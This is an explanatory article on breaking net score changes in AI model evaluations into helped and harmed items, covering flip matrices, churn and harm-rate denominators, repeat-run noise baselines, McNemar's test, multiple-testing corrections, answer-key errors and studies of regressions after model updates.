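# Decomposing net score changes into helped and harmed cases in model evaluations

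## What does a net score change leave out?

An evaluation of an AI model is a set of questions or tasks with a fixed rule for scoring the answers. Developers run evaluations when they build a model and again when they change it by training it further, compressing it, rewriting its instructions, or connecting it to tools or a document search. They usually report the result as one number, the new average score minus the old one. If a model answered 70% of the questions correctly last month and answers 72% now, they report an improvement of two percentage points.

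A net score change is the share of answers that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong, so it leaves out how large each share was. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (Cai, Mansimov and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a one-point gain in which the new model corrects 6% of the test cases and introduces errors on another 5%. It also describes a hypothetical virtual assistant that gets better overall but stops understanding the way one user likes to ask about local traffic. Engineers call this regression, the software term for something that worked and has stopped working, or a failure of backward compatibility.

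### The flip matrix

Counting the two kinds of change requires a paired evaluation, in which the old and new versions of a system answer the same items (questions or tasks) and the same rule scores both sets of answers. Each item then falls into one of the four cells of a two-by-two table called the flip matrix. Here is the flip matrix for two candidate updates, A and B, on an invented test of 1,000 items, 700 of which the old system got right.

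| | Correct after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before | A: 690, B: 570 | A: 10, B: 130 | 700 |
| Wrong before | A: 30, B: 150 | A: 270, B: 150 | 300 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

A helpful flip is an item that changes from wrong to correct, and a harmful flip is one that changes from correct to wrong. "Harmful" here means only that a correct answer was lost. Update A produces 30 helpful flips and 10 harmful ones, while update B produces 150 and 130. Both updates raise the number of correct answers by 20, to 720.

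| Measure | Definition | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net change | (helpful − harmful) ÷ all items | +2.0 points | +2.0 points |
| Churn | (helpful + harmful) ÷ all items | 4.0% | 28.0% |
| Harm rate | harmful ÷ items correct before | 1.4% | 18.6% |
| Recovery rate | helpful ÷ items wrong before | 10.0% | 50.0% |

Update B breaks nearly one in five of the answers that the old system got right, while update A breaks one in seventy. Which update a developer should prefer depends on how many repairs make up for one breakage, which cannot be determined from the table. But a developer who sees only "+2 points" cannot tell that the updates differ in this way.

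Papers use different names for the same cells. *Polytropos* (2026), a study of how vision-language models describe cultural objects, sorts items into kept, lost, gained and neither. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, use the terms "recoveries" and "regressions".

The contrast between A and B is realistic. Mitra and Mahmud had one language model rewrite another's prompts and compared the answers before and after on test questions not used in the rewriting. On 49 legal questions about hearsay evidence, two models' scores each changed by one question, but 13 outcomes changed for one model (seven fixed, six broken) and 17 for the other (eight fixed, nine broken). In five of their nine configurations, churn was at least five times the net change.

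A net change of zero can hide just as many helped and harmed cases. In *Rethinking Video Agents*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) let models request extra clips and frames before giving a final answer about a video. On a benchmark of 3,200 questions, Qwen 3.7 Flash scored 53.16% both with and without this option, because it corrected 250 errors but changed 250 correct answers to wrong ones. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) give a smaller example, in which they relabelled the options of multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 39 of 50 right both times, losing five correct answers and gaining five. They chose this example after the fact, and repeating the original prompt also changed four answers, so some of the changes are ordinary run-to-run variation.

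Churn counts helpful and harmful flips together, so it does not measure damage. In another of Mitra and Mahmud's tests, on 38 privacy tasks, ten outcomes changed for each of two models. One model had seven repairs and three breakages, while the other had ten repairs. When a report gives both churn and net change, readers can calculate the two counts. Harmful flips are the difference between churn and net change, divided by two, and helpful flips are their sum, divided by two. For update B, that gives (28 − 2) ÷ 2, or 13% of the items broken, and (28 + 2) ÷ 2, or 15% fixed.

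"Churn" also has an older and wider meaning. Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, use it for the share of items on which the prediction changes at all. With two possible answers, every changed prediction is also a flip in correctness. With more than two, a system can swap one wrong answer for another, as GPT-4o did on one of the relabelled questions, and the item goes under "wrong both times" in the flip matrix. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, think such swaps should be counted separately, because users learn to work around a system's familiar mistakes and a new mistake disrupts the workaround. From here on, churn means only flips in correctness.

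Pairing also requires a rule for missing answers. Zhang and colleagues score a question as wrong if the model never answers it, while Satla and Nagaraj leave such questions out of the comparison. Under the first rule, an answer cut off halfway can count as a harmful flip, so a new version that often runs out of space will look more harmful than it would under the second.

### What the two averages allow

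Suppose that only the averages are available, 70% before and 72% after. How many harmful flips could there have been?

Write a for the old accuracy, b for the new accuracy, h for harmful flips and g for helpful flips, all as shares of the items. A harmful flip is an item that the old system got right, so h cannot exceed a. It is also an item that the new system gets wrong, so h cannot exceed 1 − b. In the other direction, the new accuracy is the old one minus the losses plus the gains, b = a − h + g. Since g is never negative, h is at least a − b whenever the score has fallen. Putting these together:

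max(0, a − b) ≤ h ≤ min(a, 1 − b)

In the invented test, the two averages are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 280 harmful flips, where the upper limit is the smaller of 700 and 280. With 280 harmful flips, the new system fixes all 300 old errors, but all 280 of its own errors are on items the old system got right, and the harm rate is 40%. Churn could be anywhere from 2% to 58%. Watson-Daniels and colleagues make the same calculation for classifiers with accuracies of 90% and 91% and get a range from 1% to 19%.

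*Distributionally Robust Group Backwards Compatibility* (Bertran, Martinez and colleagues, 2021) proves the ceiling on harmful flips for model updates. A harmful flip requires the old system to be right and the new one to be wrong, and two events cannot happen together more often than either happens alone. Average scores are therefore more informative near the top of the scale. If a new system gets 99% of items right, harmful flips cannot exceed 1% of the items, whatever the old system did.

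In some settings, researchers can only put bounds on the numbers of helped and harmed cases. Companies often test a change to a website with an A/B test, which shows the old version to one random group of users and the new version to another. No user sees both, so nobody can fill in the flip matrix. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) considers a case in which half the users click under each version. The change might have affected no one, or it might have won over half the users and put off the other half. More data would not settle the question, because nobody can observe what the same person would have done under the other version. Researchers can still compute the tightest possible range, which in the simple case is the one above (statisticians call its limits the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds).

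Kallus also shows how to narrow the range by computing the limits separately within groups of similar people and adding them up, so that a rise in one group can no longer offset a fall in another. The method works equally well on published benchmark scores that are broken down by category. For Qwen 3.7 Flash on the video benchmark, the overall scores are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 1,499 harmful flips. Zhang and colleagues also list scores for ten question categories. On questions about action and motion, the model went from 97 correct answers to 90, which requires at least seven harmful flips. Summing the limits over all ten categories narrows the range to between 28 and 1,217. An outsider could therefore have established that there were some harmful flips despite the unchanged overall score, but not that there were 250.

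A model developer is in a far better position than the company with the website, because both versions of the model can answer every item. The developer normally already has the item-by-item scores, since the average came from them, so filling in the matrix takes no further model runs.

### Why the same rates can help a weak system and hurt a strong one

Net change depends on the harm rate and the recovery rate, but also on how many items each of them has to work on. The items open to repair are those that were wrong before, a share of 1 − a. The items open to damage are those that were correct, a share of a. Helpful flips are therefore (1 − a) times the recovery rate, harmful flips are a times the harm rate, and subtracting gives

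net change = (1 − old accuracy) × recovery rate − old accuracy × harm rate

For update A, the net change is 0.3 × 10% − 0.7 × 1.43%, or 3 points minus 1. For update B, it is 0.3 × 50% − 0.7 × 18.57%, or 15 points minus 13.

The net change is zero when the harm rate equals the recovery rate times (1 − a) ÷ a, where a is the baseline accuracy. At 50% accuracy, this means the two rates are equal. At 70%, a harm rate three-sevenths of the recovery rate cancels the gain, and at 95%, one-nineteenth does, because there are nineteen correct answers to break for every wrong one to fix. For example, a procedure that fixes 38% of a system's errors and breaks 2% of its correct answers would raise the score of a system with 700 of 1,000 items correct by ten points, fixing 114 answers and breaking 14. If the system had 950 correct, the same procedure would fix 19 and break 19, leaving the score unchanged.

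*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 language models by having them reconsider their own answers without any new information. Meta's small model Llama-3.1-8B initially answered 17.4% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B initially answered 89.3% of a set of yes-or-no reading questions correctly. On reconsidering, each model corrected 35% of its errors, but the small model changed 19.1% of its correct answers to wrong ones, compared with only 5.4% for the large model. The large model did at least as well on both rates, yet its score fell by 1.1 points while the small model's rose by 25.5. This happened because the small model started with 1,089 errors and only 230 correct answers, while the large model started with 349 errors and 2,921 correct answers.

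The formula is exact for any one set of items, but it can't forecast results at a higher accuracy because the two rates may change. The errors that remain in a strong system may be harder to fix, and its correct answers may be harder to disrupt. Even so, as systems approach the top of a benchmark, a change can raise the score only if it harms a very small share of the answers that were already correct.

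### Which denominator

Researchers have used at least four different denominators to convert the number of harmful flips into a percentage.

The most common measure in work on model updates is the negative flip rate, which comes from *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), a study of image classifiers. It divides harmful flips by all items, giving the chance that a randomly drawn test item went from correct to wrong. The harm rate divides harmful flips by the items that were correct before the update, giving the chance that a correct answer someone could have relied on is now wrong. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) reports the share of correct answers that stay correct, called backward trust compatibility, which equals one minus the harm rate.

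Srivastava and colleagues saw a weakness in measuring only the share of the old system's correct answers that the new system keeps. Suppose the old system gets 990 of 1,000 items right and the new one gets 992, having fixed all ten old errors and made eight new ones. The new system keeps more than 99% of the old correct answers, but all its errors are new, so any filter or routine that people built around the old errors is now useless. They therefore add a second score, the share of the new system's errors that the old system also made. Cai and colleagues use its complement, negative flip impact, which is the number of harmful flips divided by the new system's total errors.

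To compare updates across datasets of different difficulty, Yan and colleagues also divide the negative flip rate by the rate expected if the two systems' errors were independent, which is the old accuracy times the new error rate. In the invented test, that expected rate is 0.7 × 0.28, or 196 items in 1,000. Real systems tend to fail on the same hard items, so the ratio normally stays well below 100%. In Yan and colleagues' experiments with ordinary retraining, it ranged from about 20% to just over 40%.

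| Harmful flips divided by | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 items (negative flip rate) | 1.0% | 13.0% |
| The 700 items correct before (harm rate) | 1.4% | 18.6% |
| The 280 items wrong after (negative flip impact) | 3.6% | 46.4% |
| The 196 expected from unrelated errors (relative negative flip rate) | 5.1% | 66.3% |

A comes out ahead of B in all four rows, but the rows leave very different impressions. An advocate for update B could truthfully say that it broke 13% of the test cases, while a critic could just as truthfully say that nearly half of its errors are new.

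The gap between the first two rows grows as the old system gets weaker, because the harm rate is the negative flip rate divided by the old accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B lost 44 correct answers when it reconsidered the mathematics problems. That is 3.3% of all 1,319 problems, but 19.1% of the 230 it had originally answered correctly. For a system that was already right 90% of the time, the two percentages would be nearly equal.

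Two papers can use the same name for rates with different denominators. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) compared an old keyword-based search method with newer neural ones, counting a search as correct if it found a relevant passage. They cite Yan and colleagues for the idea of a negative flip, but their "negative-flip rate" divides by the number of searches that succeeded under the old method, which makes it the harm rate. On one collection of financial questions, a new method lost 28 of 306 earlier successes, a rate of 9.2%. Yan and colleagues' definition divides by all 648 searches, which gives 4.3%. The 9.2% therefore can't be compared directly with negative-flip rates from the image-classification work.

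The harm rate is undefined if the old system got nothing right. This happened to Irankhah and Arif on multi-step questions, under a strict rule that required the single top result to contain every relevant passage. The rate's denominator also changes with the old system, so harm rates measured against different old systems describe different sets of items. The rate for a weaker old system covers fewer items, probably the easier ones. Reporting the counts in all four cells lets readers compute any of these rates, which makes the choice of headline percentage matter much less.

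### Scores that are not simply right or wrong

Many evaluations give partial credit. One way to handle them is to set a pass mark and count flips across it. Mitra and Mahmud did this for the privacy tasks, where an answer passed if its combined score reached 0.7. This method keeps the flip matrix but discards the size of each score change. A drop from 0.71 to 0.69 counts as a harmful flip, but a drop from 0.69 to zero does not.

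The alternative is to keep the scores and split the change by direction. Each item's difference is its new score minus its old score. The total gain is the sum of the positive differences, and the total loss is the sum of the sizes of the negative ones. The change in the average score is the total gain minus the total loss, divided by the number of items. If scores can only be 0 or 1, the total gain is the number of helpful flips and the total loss is the number of harmful flips.

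For tasks such as summarising dialogue, Echterhoff and colleagues report the share of items that gained and the share that lost, together with the average size of a gain and of a loss. Both the shares and the sizes are needed. Under a fine-grained score, almost every summary's score changes a little when the model changes, so a large share of losses may consist of trivial differences, and a small share may include a few severe drops.

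The size of a net change also depends on how tasks are weighted. *After the Fix* (2026), a study of how corrected experience transfers between agent tasks, scores work against a rubric of separate items and gives each task equal weight. In one setting, the agents improved on 49 rubric items and got worse on 34, but the net gain was only 0.36 points with each task counted equally. In another, they gained 5.35 points of credit and lost 13.61, so the net fall of about eight points included a real benefit.

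## How many flips would appear if nothing had changed?

The counts in a flip matrix include flips that happen by chance. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so if a developer runs an unchanged system twice, some items will flip from correct to wrong and others from wrong to correct.

Suppose a system answers item i correctly with probability pᵢ, and its runs are independent. The chance that it gets the item right on the first run and wrong on the second is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the chance of the reverse is the same. The expected shares of harmful and helpful flips are therefore both equal to the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all items. Items with a 50% chance add the most, an expected quarter of a flip in each direction, while items that the system always gets right or always gets wrong add nothing.

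Suppose a system always answers 600 of 1,000 items correctly, always fails another 200, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 200. It will score about 700. On a second run it will lose about 50 of those 700 correct answers and gain about 50 others, which is 5% of all items in each direction. Someone who mistook the second run for an updated system would report churn of 10%, a harm rate of 7.1% and a recovery rate of 16.7%.

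Chance flips cancel out, on average, in the net change, but they inflate the counts of both helped and harmed cases. Update A in the invented test produced only 40 flips, fewer than this system produces with no update. Whether A's ten harmful flips reflect the update or chance depends on how consistent the old system's results were from run to run.

### The repeat-run baseline

To measure this noise, a developer can run the unchanged system twice on the same items and count the flips, which gives a repeat-run baseline. Satla and Nagaraj used an exact repeat of each prompt as the control in their study of relabelled and reordered answer options. For ten model versions, reordering the options changed 113 of 500 answers, while repeating the prompt changed 26. Of the 113 changes, 33 were harmful flips, 48 were helpful flips, and the rest went from one wrong answer to another. For thirteen other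 versions, which ran with different settings, reordering changed two of 645 answers and repetition changed one, so one model's baseline can't be used for another.

Satla and Nagaraj had requested temperature zero for those ten versions. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely next word. In practice the output can still vary. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly affects the result, and that order depends on the hardware, the software and which other requests the machine is processing. A tiny difference can change which word the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that word.

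Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, measured the effect on Llama-3.1-8B with a set of benchmarks containing 25,282 items.

| What changed | Churn | Net change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the same command again) | 1.31% | +0.02 points |
| One processor instead of eight | 2.40% | +0.01 points |
| A different type of processor | 2.73% | +0.14 points |
| Different software for running the model | 2.76% | +0.08 points |
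| Model compressed to 8-bit numbers | 8.71% | +0.04 points |
| 8-bit numbers in the attention calculation and its stored memory only | 9.03% | −0.79 points |

The first four rows should make no difference in theory, yet moving to other hardware or software doubled the number of flips. If a new version will run on different machines, the baseline should include that move, or the developer will blame the model for flips that come from the machines.

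Many evaluations use a second language model as the judge, and its verdicts also vary. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran a judge on the same prompts and responses. The total score moved by about a point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts.

How much of the churn is left after allowing for the baseline? Write pᵢ for the old version's chance of answering item i correctly and qᵢ for the new version's. The expected churn between the versions is the average of pᵢ(1 − qᵢ) + qᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Running each version twice gives two baselines, and their average is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + qᵢ(1 − qᵢ). Subtracting leaves

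churn between versions − average of the two baselines = average of (qᵢ − pᵢ)²

The excess churn is the mean squared change in each item's chance of a correct answer. It is zero if no item changed, and it gives most weight to large shifts. An item that falls from 100% to 0% adds a full flip, while one that falls from 90% to 70% adds only 0.04 of a flip. Both versions need a repeat run, because if the new version is steadier than the old one, subtracting only the old version's baseline removes too much. *Behind Aggregate Scores* also recommends repeating each setup unchanged.

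### Regression to the mean

Developers often keep a list of questions that the current system gets right and check each new version against it. In the example above, the list would contain 700 questions, about 100 of which the system got right by luck. A second run of the same system would answer about 650 of them correctly, so the score would drop from 100% to 93% although nothing had changed. A list of known failures has the opposite bias, since a second run would appear to fix 50 of the system's 300 errors.

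Statisticians call this regression to the mean, which is unrelated to the software meaning of "regression". Items selected for an extreme result on one run tend to give a less extreme result on the next. Losses and gains offset each other in the full flip matrix, but a list drawn from one row shows only the losses or only the gains.

The remedy is to pick the items with one run, then run both versions again and compare the new version's score on the 700 questions with the old version's fresh score of about 650. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) follows this procedure in studying models that revise the software they use to play a set of games. The researchers took cases with unusually large gains or losses and reran the original and revised software side by side, three times each. They expected the differences to shrink because they had chosen extreme cases. They did not compare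 new runs with old scores, because the model's provider might have changed something in the meantime.

### Is the net change larger than chance?

McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947, checks whether flips in one direction outnumber flips in the other by more than chance would explain. Only the two flip cells matter, because an item with the same result under both versions favours neither. The statistic is

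(helpful − harmful)² ÷ (helpful + harmful)

If the two versions are equally accurate, the test statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. For update A, with 30 helpful and 10 harmful flips, it is 400 ÷ 40 = 10. For update B, with 150 and 130, it is 400 ÷ 280 = 1.4. The same two-point gain is therefore strong evidence of improvement for A but weak evidence for B. With B's proportions of helpful and harmful flips, a test would need about 2,700 items for the statistic to reach 3.84.

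When there are few flips (a common rule is fewer than 25), analysts use an exact version of the test that treats each flip as a fair coin toss. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided form of it to look for damage. The last two rows of their table have almost the same churn but clearly different test results. With the whole model in 8-bit numbers, harmful and helpful flips were about equal. With only the attention calculation in 8-bit numbers, about 1,240 of some 2,280 flips were harmful, and chance would produce an imbalance that large less than once in 50,000 tries. A rule that treated any churn above 5% as damage would have flagged both.

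The standard error of the net change carries the same information in a form that gives a margin of error. With churn and net change written as fractions, it is

√[(churn − net change²) ÷ number of items]

| | Net change | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update A, paired | +2.0 points | 0.63 | +0.8 to +3.2 |
| Update B, paired | +2.0 points | 1.67 | −1.3 to +5.3 |
| Either update, from the two averages alone | +2.0 points | 2.03 | −2.0 to +6.0 |

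The last row treats the two scores as if they came from different sets of questions. Readers who have only the published averages can do no better, but this method makes update A's clear gain look like noise. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calls the extra precision from pairing "free".

McNemar's test applies only to the net change. If an update truly fixed 250 items and broke 250 others, the statistic would be zero. The results therefore don't show that update B's 130 harmful flips are noise or that update A's ten are real.

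### Related questions and repeated answers

These formulas assume that the items are independent. In many benchmarks they aren't, because several questions are about the same passage or are translations of one another. A model that misreads a passage may get every question about it wrong. Treating each group of related questions as one unit when computing the margin of error corrects for this. When Miller did this for Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error of the score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On another reading test it rose by only 10%.

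Treating repeated answers to one question as if they came from separate questions makes the result look far more certain than it is. A developer should instead average the answers to each question and compare the averages. For the same reason, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions together with all their paraphrases. It also compares two samples from the same model to check that the method finds no drift when the model hasn't changed.

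*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the noise caused by a model's varying answers to the same question from the noise caused by the choice of questions. Pairing, which compares two models question by question, removes much of the second kind because similar models tend to do badly on the same questions. In most of Wang's comparisons, varying answers were then the larger source of noise, which averaging over repeated answers reduces. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference between two typical models must reach 11 points to be significant without pairing or averaging. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

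*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) puts less emphasis on repeats. Based on 99 Python problems, it recommends a pilot of two or three runs to measure how much the answers vary, then using most of the remaining budget for more problems. The two positions are compatible. More problems help when the uncertainty comes mainly from the choice of problems, as it often does for a single model's score. In a paired comparison, repeats may help more than extra problems, and only repeats can show whether a particular item changed.

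Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the noise, unless the model will run at that setting. At temperature zero, a model with a 51% chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly will always answer it correctly. If an update lowers that chance to 49%, the model will always answer incorrectly, so a two-point drop looks like a complete reversal. A fall from 95% to 55% would not show up, because the model would answer correctly both before and after the update.

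### Which items really changed?

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, adapted the Reliable Change Index to this problem. Clinical psychologists use the index to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than the questionnaire's measurement error. Cacioli treated each test question as a patient and used 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, with 500 each from physics, law, psychology and economics. Four small open models, in two pairs, each answered every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for 80,000 answers in total.

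For each question, the index is the change in the share of correct answers divided by the standard error of that change. Cacioli estimated the standard error by splitting the ten answers into random halves and checking how well the halves agreed. A question counts as reliably changed if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96. For both pairs, this requires a shift of at least two answers in ten.

| | Llama 3 to 3.1 (8B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) to 3 (8B) |
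|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| Questions reliably improved | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Questions reliably worse | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Total reliably changed | 21.3% | 28.0% |

Scores rose by two or three points, but results changed on between a fifth and just over a quarter of the questions. Among those questions, the median shift was five answers in ten for Llama and nine in ten for Qwen.

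Cacioli also compared the Llama results with the usual method, a single run of each version at temperature zero. The single runs flagged 329 questions as changed, and the ten-sample method did not support 83 of these, or 25%. They also missed 179 of the 425 questions that the ten-sample method had identified, or 42%. (The paper describes the 25% as a share of unchanged questions, but the denominator is the questions that the single runs flagged. About 5% of the unchanged questions were flagged wrongly.)

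There are several reasons to treat the totals with caution. The models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems. The detailed analysis excluded more than half of the questions (1,048 for Llama and 1,348 for Qwen) because both versions scored exactly zero or exactly ten on them. Some of the pattern looks like regression to the mean. Among the Llama questions in that analysis, 163 of the 454 with the lowest initial scores improved and none got worse, while 105 of the 187 with the highest got worse and none improved. Cacioli argues that regression to the mean cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama got worse in physics and Qwen in law.

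A more serious weakness is that the method applies one standard error to every question. If both versions have an even chance of answering a question correctly, their scores out of ten differ by two or more about half the time. The index would classify all of those differences as reliable. A shift of five or more would occur by chance only about 4% of the time, so the large shifts are much better evidence than the totals.

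Cacioli's check against chance is inconclusive. Cacioli shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and recorded how many improvements or deteriorations appeared. Qwen's 254 deteriorations were below the 95th percentile of 299. For Llama, the paper reports 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations, both above the threshold of 229. But these add up to 591 changed questions, whereas the 21.3% in the table corresponds to 426. The table's percentages imply about 220 improvements and 206 deteriorations, both below the threshold.

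The thresholds also suggest that the shuffle kept each question's ten answers together, so it reversed only the direction of each change. Assigning random directions to 426 and 560 changes gives 95th percentiles of about 230 and 299, almost exactly the reported values. This check can show that improvements outnumber deteriorations, but not that either exceeds noise. Qwen's deteriorations could not have passed it because they were fewer than half of the changes, but they may still be real.

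Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, ran a stronger version of the experiment on three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model answered 900 questions on specialist knowledge, olympiad mathematics and following instructions, 50 times per question. A question counted as changed if the difference between its two sets of 50 answers passed a significance test and its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points. To check against chance, Xu and Wu pooled the 100 answers to each question and randomly split them into two new sets, which makes the two versions equivalent on every question. With the answers shuffled this way, the 95th percentile of the share of questions that changed was 0.0% in each of the nine comparisons (three upgrades on three benchmarks). In the real data, between 12% and 24% of questions changed, and in the six comparisons where the average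 rose, between 4.4% and 8.3% got reliably worse.

They then drew one answer per question from each model, as an ordinary evaluation would, and compared the resulting flips with the full data. There were 175 harmful flips across the nine comparisons.

| What 50 answers per version showed | Harmful flips in single answers |
|---|---|
| Reliably worse | 87 |
| Practically unchanged | 26 |
| Inconclusive | 54 |
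| Reliably improved | 8 |

Of the 175 harmful flips in the single answers, 87 matched a reliable deterioration. Another 115 questions had become reliably worse without appearing as harmful flips. The total of 175 was close to the 202 questions that had reliably worsened, but a developer could not have relied on the flips to identify those questions. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models were often uncertain, so they expect the share of changed questions to differ on other tests.

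### Irrelevant text that leaves the score alone

Repeated sampling can also reveal instability in a model that hasn't been updated. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) of meaningless invented words before test questions. A reliable model should ignore these words. The researchers asked each question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, using ten different texts, and measured how much each question's success rate changed.

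The researchers report the average size of these movements, ignoring direction, and the average drop among the worst-affected tenth of questions. Both measures would be above zero even if the text had no effect, because averaging sizes counts random movements in either direction as positive, and choosing the worst tenth produces a drop through regression to the mean. They therefore simulated the experiment using only answers given without the extra text, and subtracted the result. These are the corrected figures for MMLU-Pro.

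| Model | Accuracy without the text | Net change | Average movement per question | Average drop in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

The text raised GPT-4.1's success rate on some questions and lowered it on others. The gains and losses were each worth about two points of total score, so the overall score did not change. On the worst-affected tenth of questions, the success rate fell by an average of about 20 percentage points. These models ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning. When told to reason first, GPT-4.1 showed an average movement of only 1.3 points and a drop of 6.4 percentage points on the worst-affected tenth.

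The affected questions differed from model to model. The average correlation between two models' movements on MMLU-Pro was 0.00, so knowing which questions are fragile for one model is almost no help in predicting which are fragile for another. A model's own uncertainty was a somewhat better guide. Questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong without the text tended to move more, though in no predictable direction. This link was strong when Zhang, Koyejo and Yang measured uncertainty and movement from the same answers, but the correlation fell to 0.21 when they used separate answers for each, because much of the apparent link came from noise that the two measurements shared.

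### Testing many things at once

If nothing has changed, a developer who tests 20 unrelated categories at the 5% level still has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The purpose of counting flips is to break an evaluation into smaller parts, which makes this problem worse.

The Holm correction limits the chance of any false alarm across a set of tests. The analyst sorts the p-values (each the probability of a result at least that extreme if nothing had changed) from smallest to largest. With 20 tests, the smallest must be below 5% ÷ 20, the next below 5% ÷ 19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) used the Holm correction with McNemar's test to compare several ways of asking multiple-choice questions. They also rotated the order of the answer options at temperature zero. With direct questions from a general-knowledge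 exam, GPT-4.1 mini changed its choice under at least one rotation on 20% of the questions, and Llama-3.1-8B on 55%.

With hundreds of items, the Holm correction becomes so strict that it misses many real changes. Xu and Wu instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items, to 5%. This suits a developer who wants a list of broken items to investigate and can tolerate a few false alarms. Kübler and colleagues suggest combining results across benchmarks to decide whether any of them got worse. Pooling all the flips works best when the damage is spread across benchmarks. If the damage is confined to one benchmark, a test based on the largest drop is the best choice.

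Correcting for the number of tests does not fix a test that wrongly assumes independence. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) checked a set of release tests on data in which nothing had changed. When the tests treated every turn of a conversation as independent, at least one raised a false alarm in 98% of trials, partly because a few heavy users could shift the results. Running a test on unchanged data is a good way to find such problems before using it to block a release.

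### Wrong answer keys

Suppose the answer key gives B but the correct answer is C. The old model answers B and the new one answers C. The evaluation records a harmful flip, although the new model has fixed an error. If the old model had answered C and the new one B, the evaluation would have recorded a helpful flip.

More runs do not help here, because if the new model always answers C, fifty samples will only make the false deterioration look more certain. The problem also grows as models improve, because real errors become rarer while the errors in the key remain. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, found this in a test of which dictionary meaning a word has in a given sentence. A panel of models flagged suspicious items, and three lexicographers reviewed them independently. The researchers changed 211 answers and removed 56 items where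 at least two lexicographers agreed. The best models score about 95% on the corrected test, close enough together that a few wrong labels could change their ranking.

The lexicographers often disagreed on the hard items, so some of these questions may have no single correct answer. A flip between two defensible answers is neither a repair nor a breakage, so it is fairest to remove the item or accept both answers.

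Developers who check the answer key for errors should review helpful flips as well as harmful ones. Reviewing only the harmful flips would remove the false ones among them but leave the false helpful flips in place, making the update look better than it is. Items that did not flip can also have errors in the key, which distort the accuracy of both versions and the denominators of the harm and recovery rates. Developers can estimate how many of these items have errors by checking a random sample.

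## Do updated, compressed and fine-tuned models lose answers they used to get right?

Researchers who compare a model's answers item by item before and after a change nearly always find that some correct answers become wrong, even when the average score rises. Many of these new errors have little to do with the improvement itself, because retraining the same model from a different random starting point can break almost as many answers as upgrading it.

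### From image classifiers to language models

In 2020, Yan and colleagues introduced the negative flip rate, the share of cases that an old model gets right and its replacement gets wrong. They compared two image-classification networks of the same design, ResNet-152, trained on the same photographs but from different random starting values. Both got 78.3% of the test images right, but on 10.4% of the images one was right and the other wrong. Replacing one network with the other would therefore turn about 5% of the answers from right to wrong and fix about as many, leaving accuracy unchanged. Replacing AlexNet, a much weaker design, with ResNet-152 greatly improved accuracy but still turned about 3% of the answers from right to wrong.

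These flips differ from the run-to-run noise of a language model. A trained image classifier normally gives the same answer each time it sees the same picture, so running it again doesn't recover a lost answer. The randomness comes from training, so the matching baseline is a second copy of the old model trained with a different random seed (the number that fixes the random choices).

A year later, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) ran this comparison on language tasks in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*. They used BERT, an early language model from Google, and GLUE, a collection of tests such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. When they retrained the smaller version of BERT with a new random seed, an average of 4.31% of the test items across seven tasks went from right to wrong. When they upgraded to the larger version, 4.57% did, although average accuracy rose by about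 1.5 points. On one task, recognising duplicate questions, the upgrade raised accuracy by 0.35 points, but 2.82% of the items went from right to wrong, about eight times the net gain. Some of the tests are small (one has about 300 items), so the averages are more reliable than the figures for single tasks.

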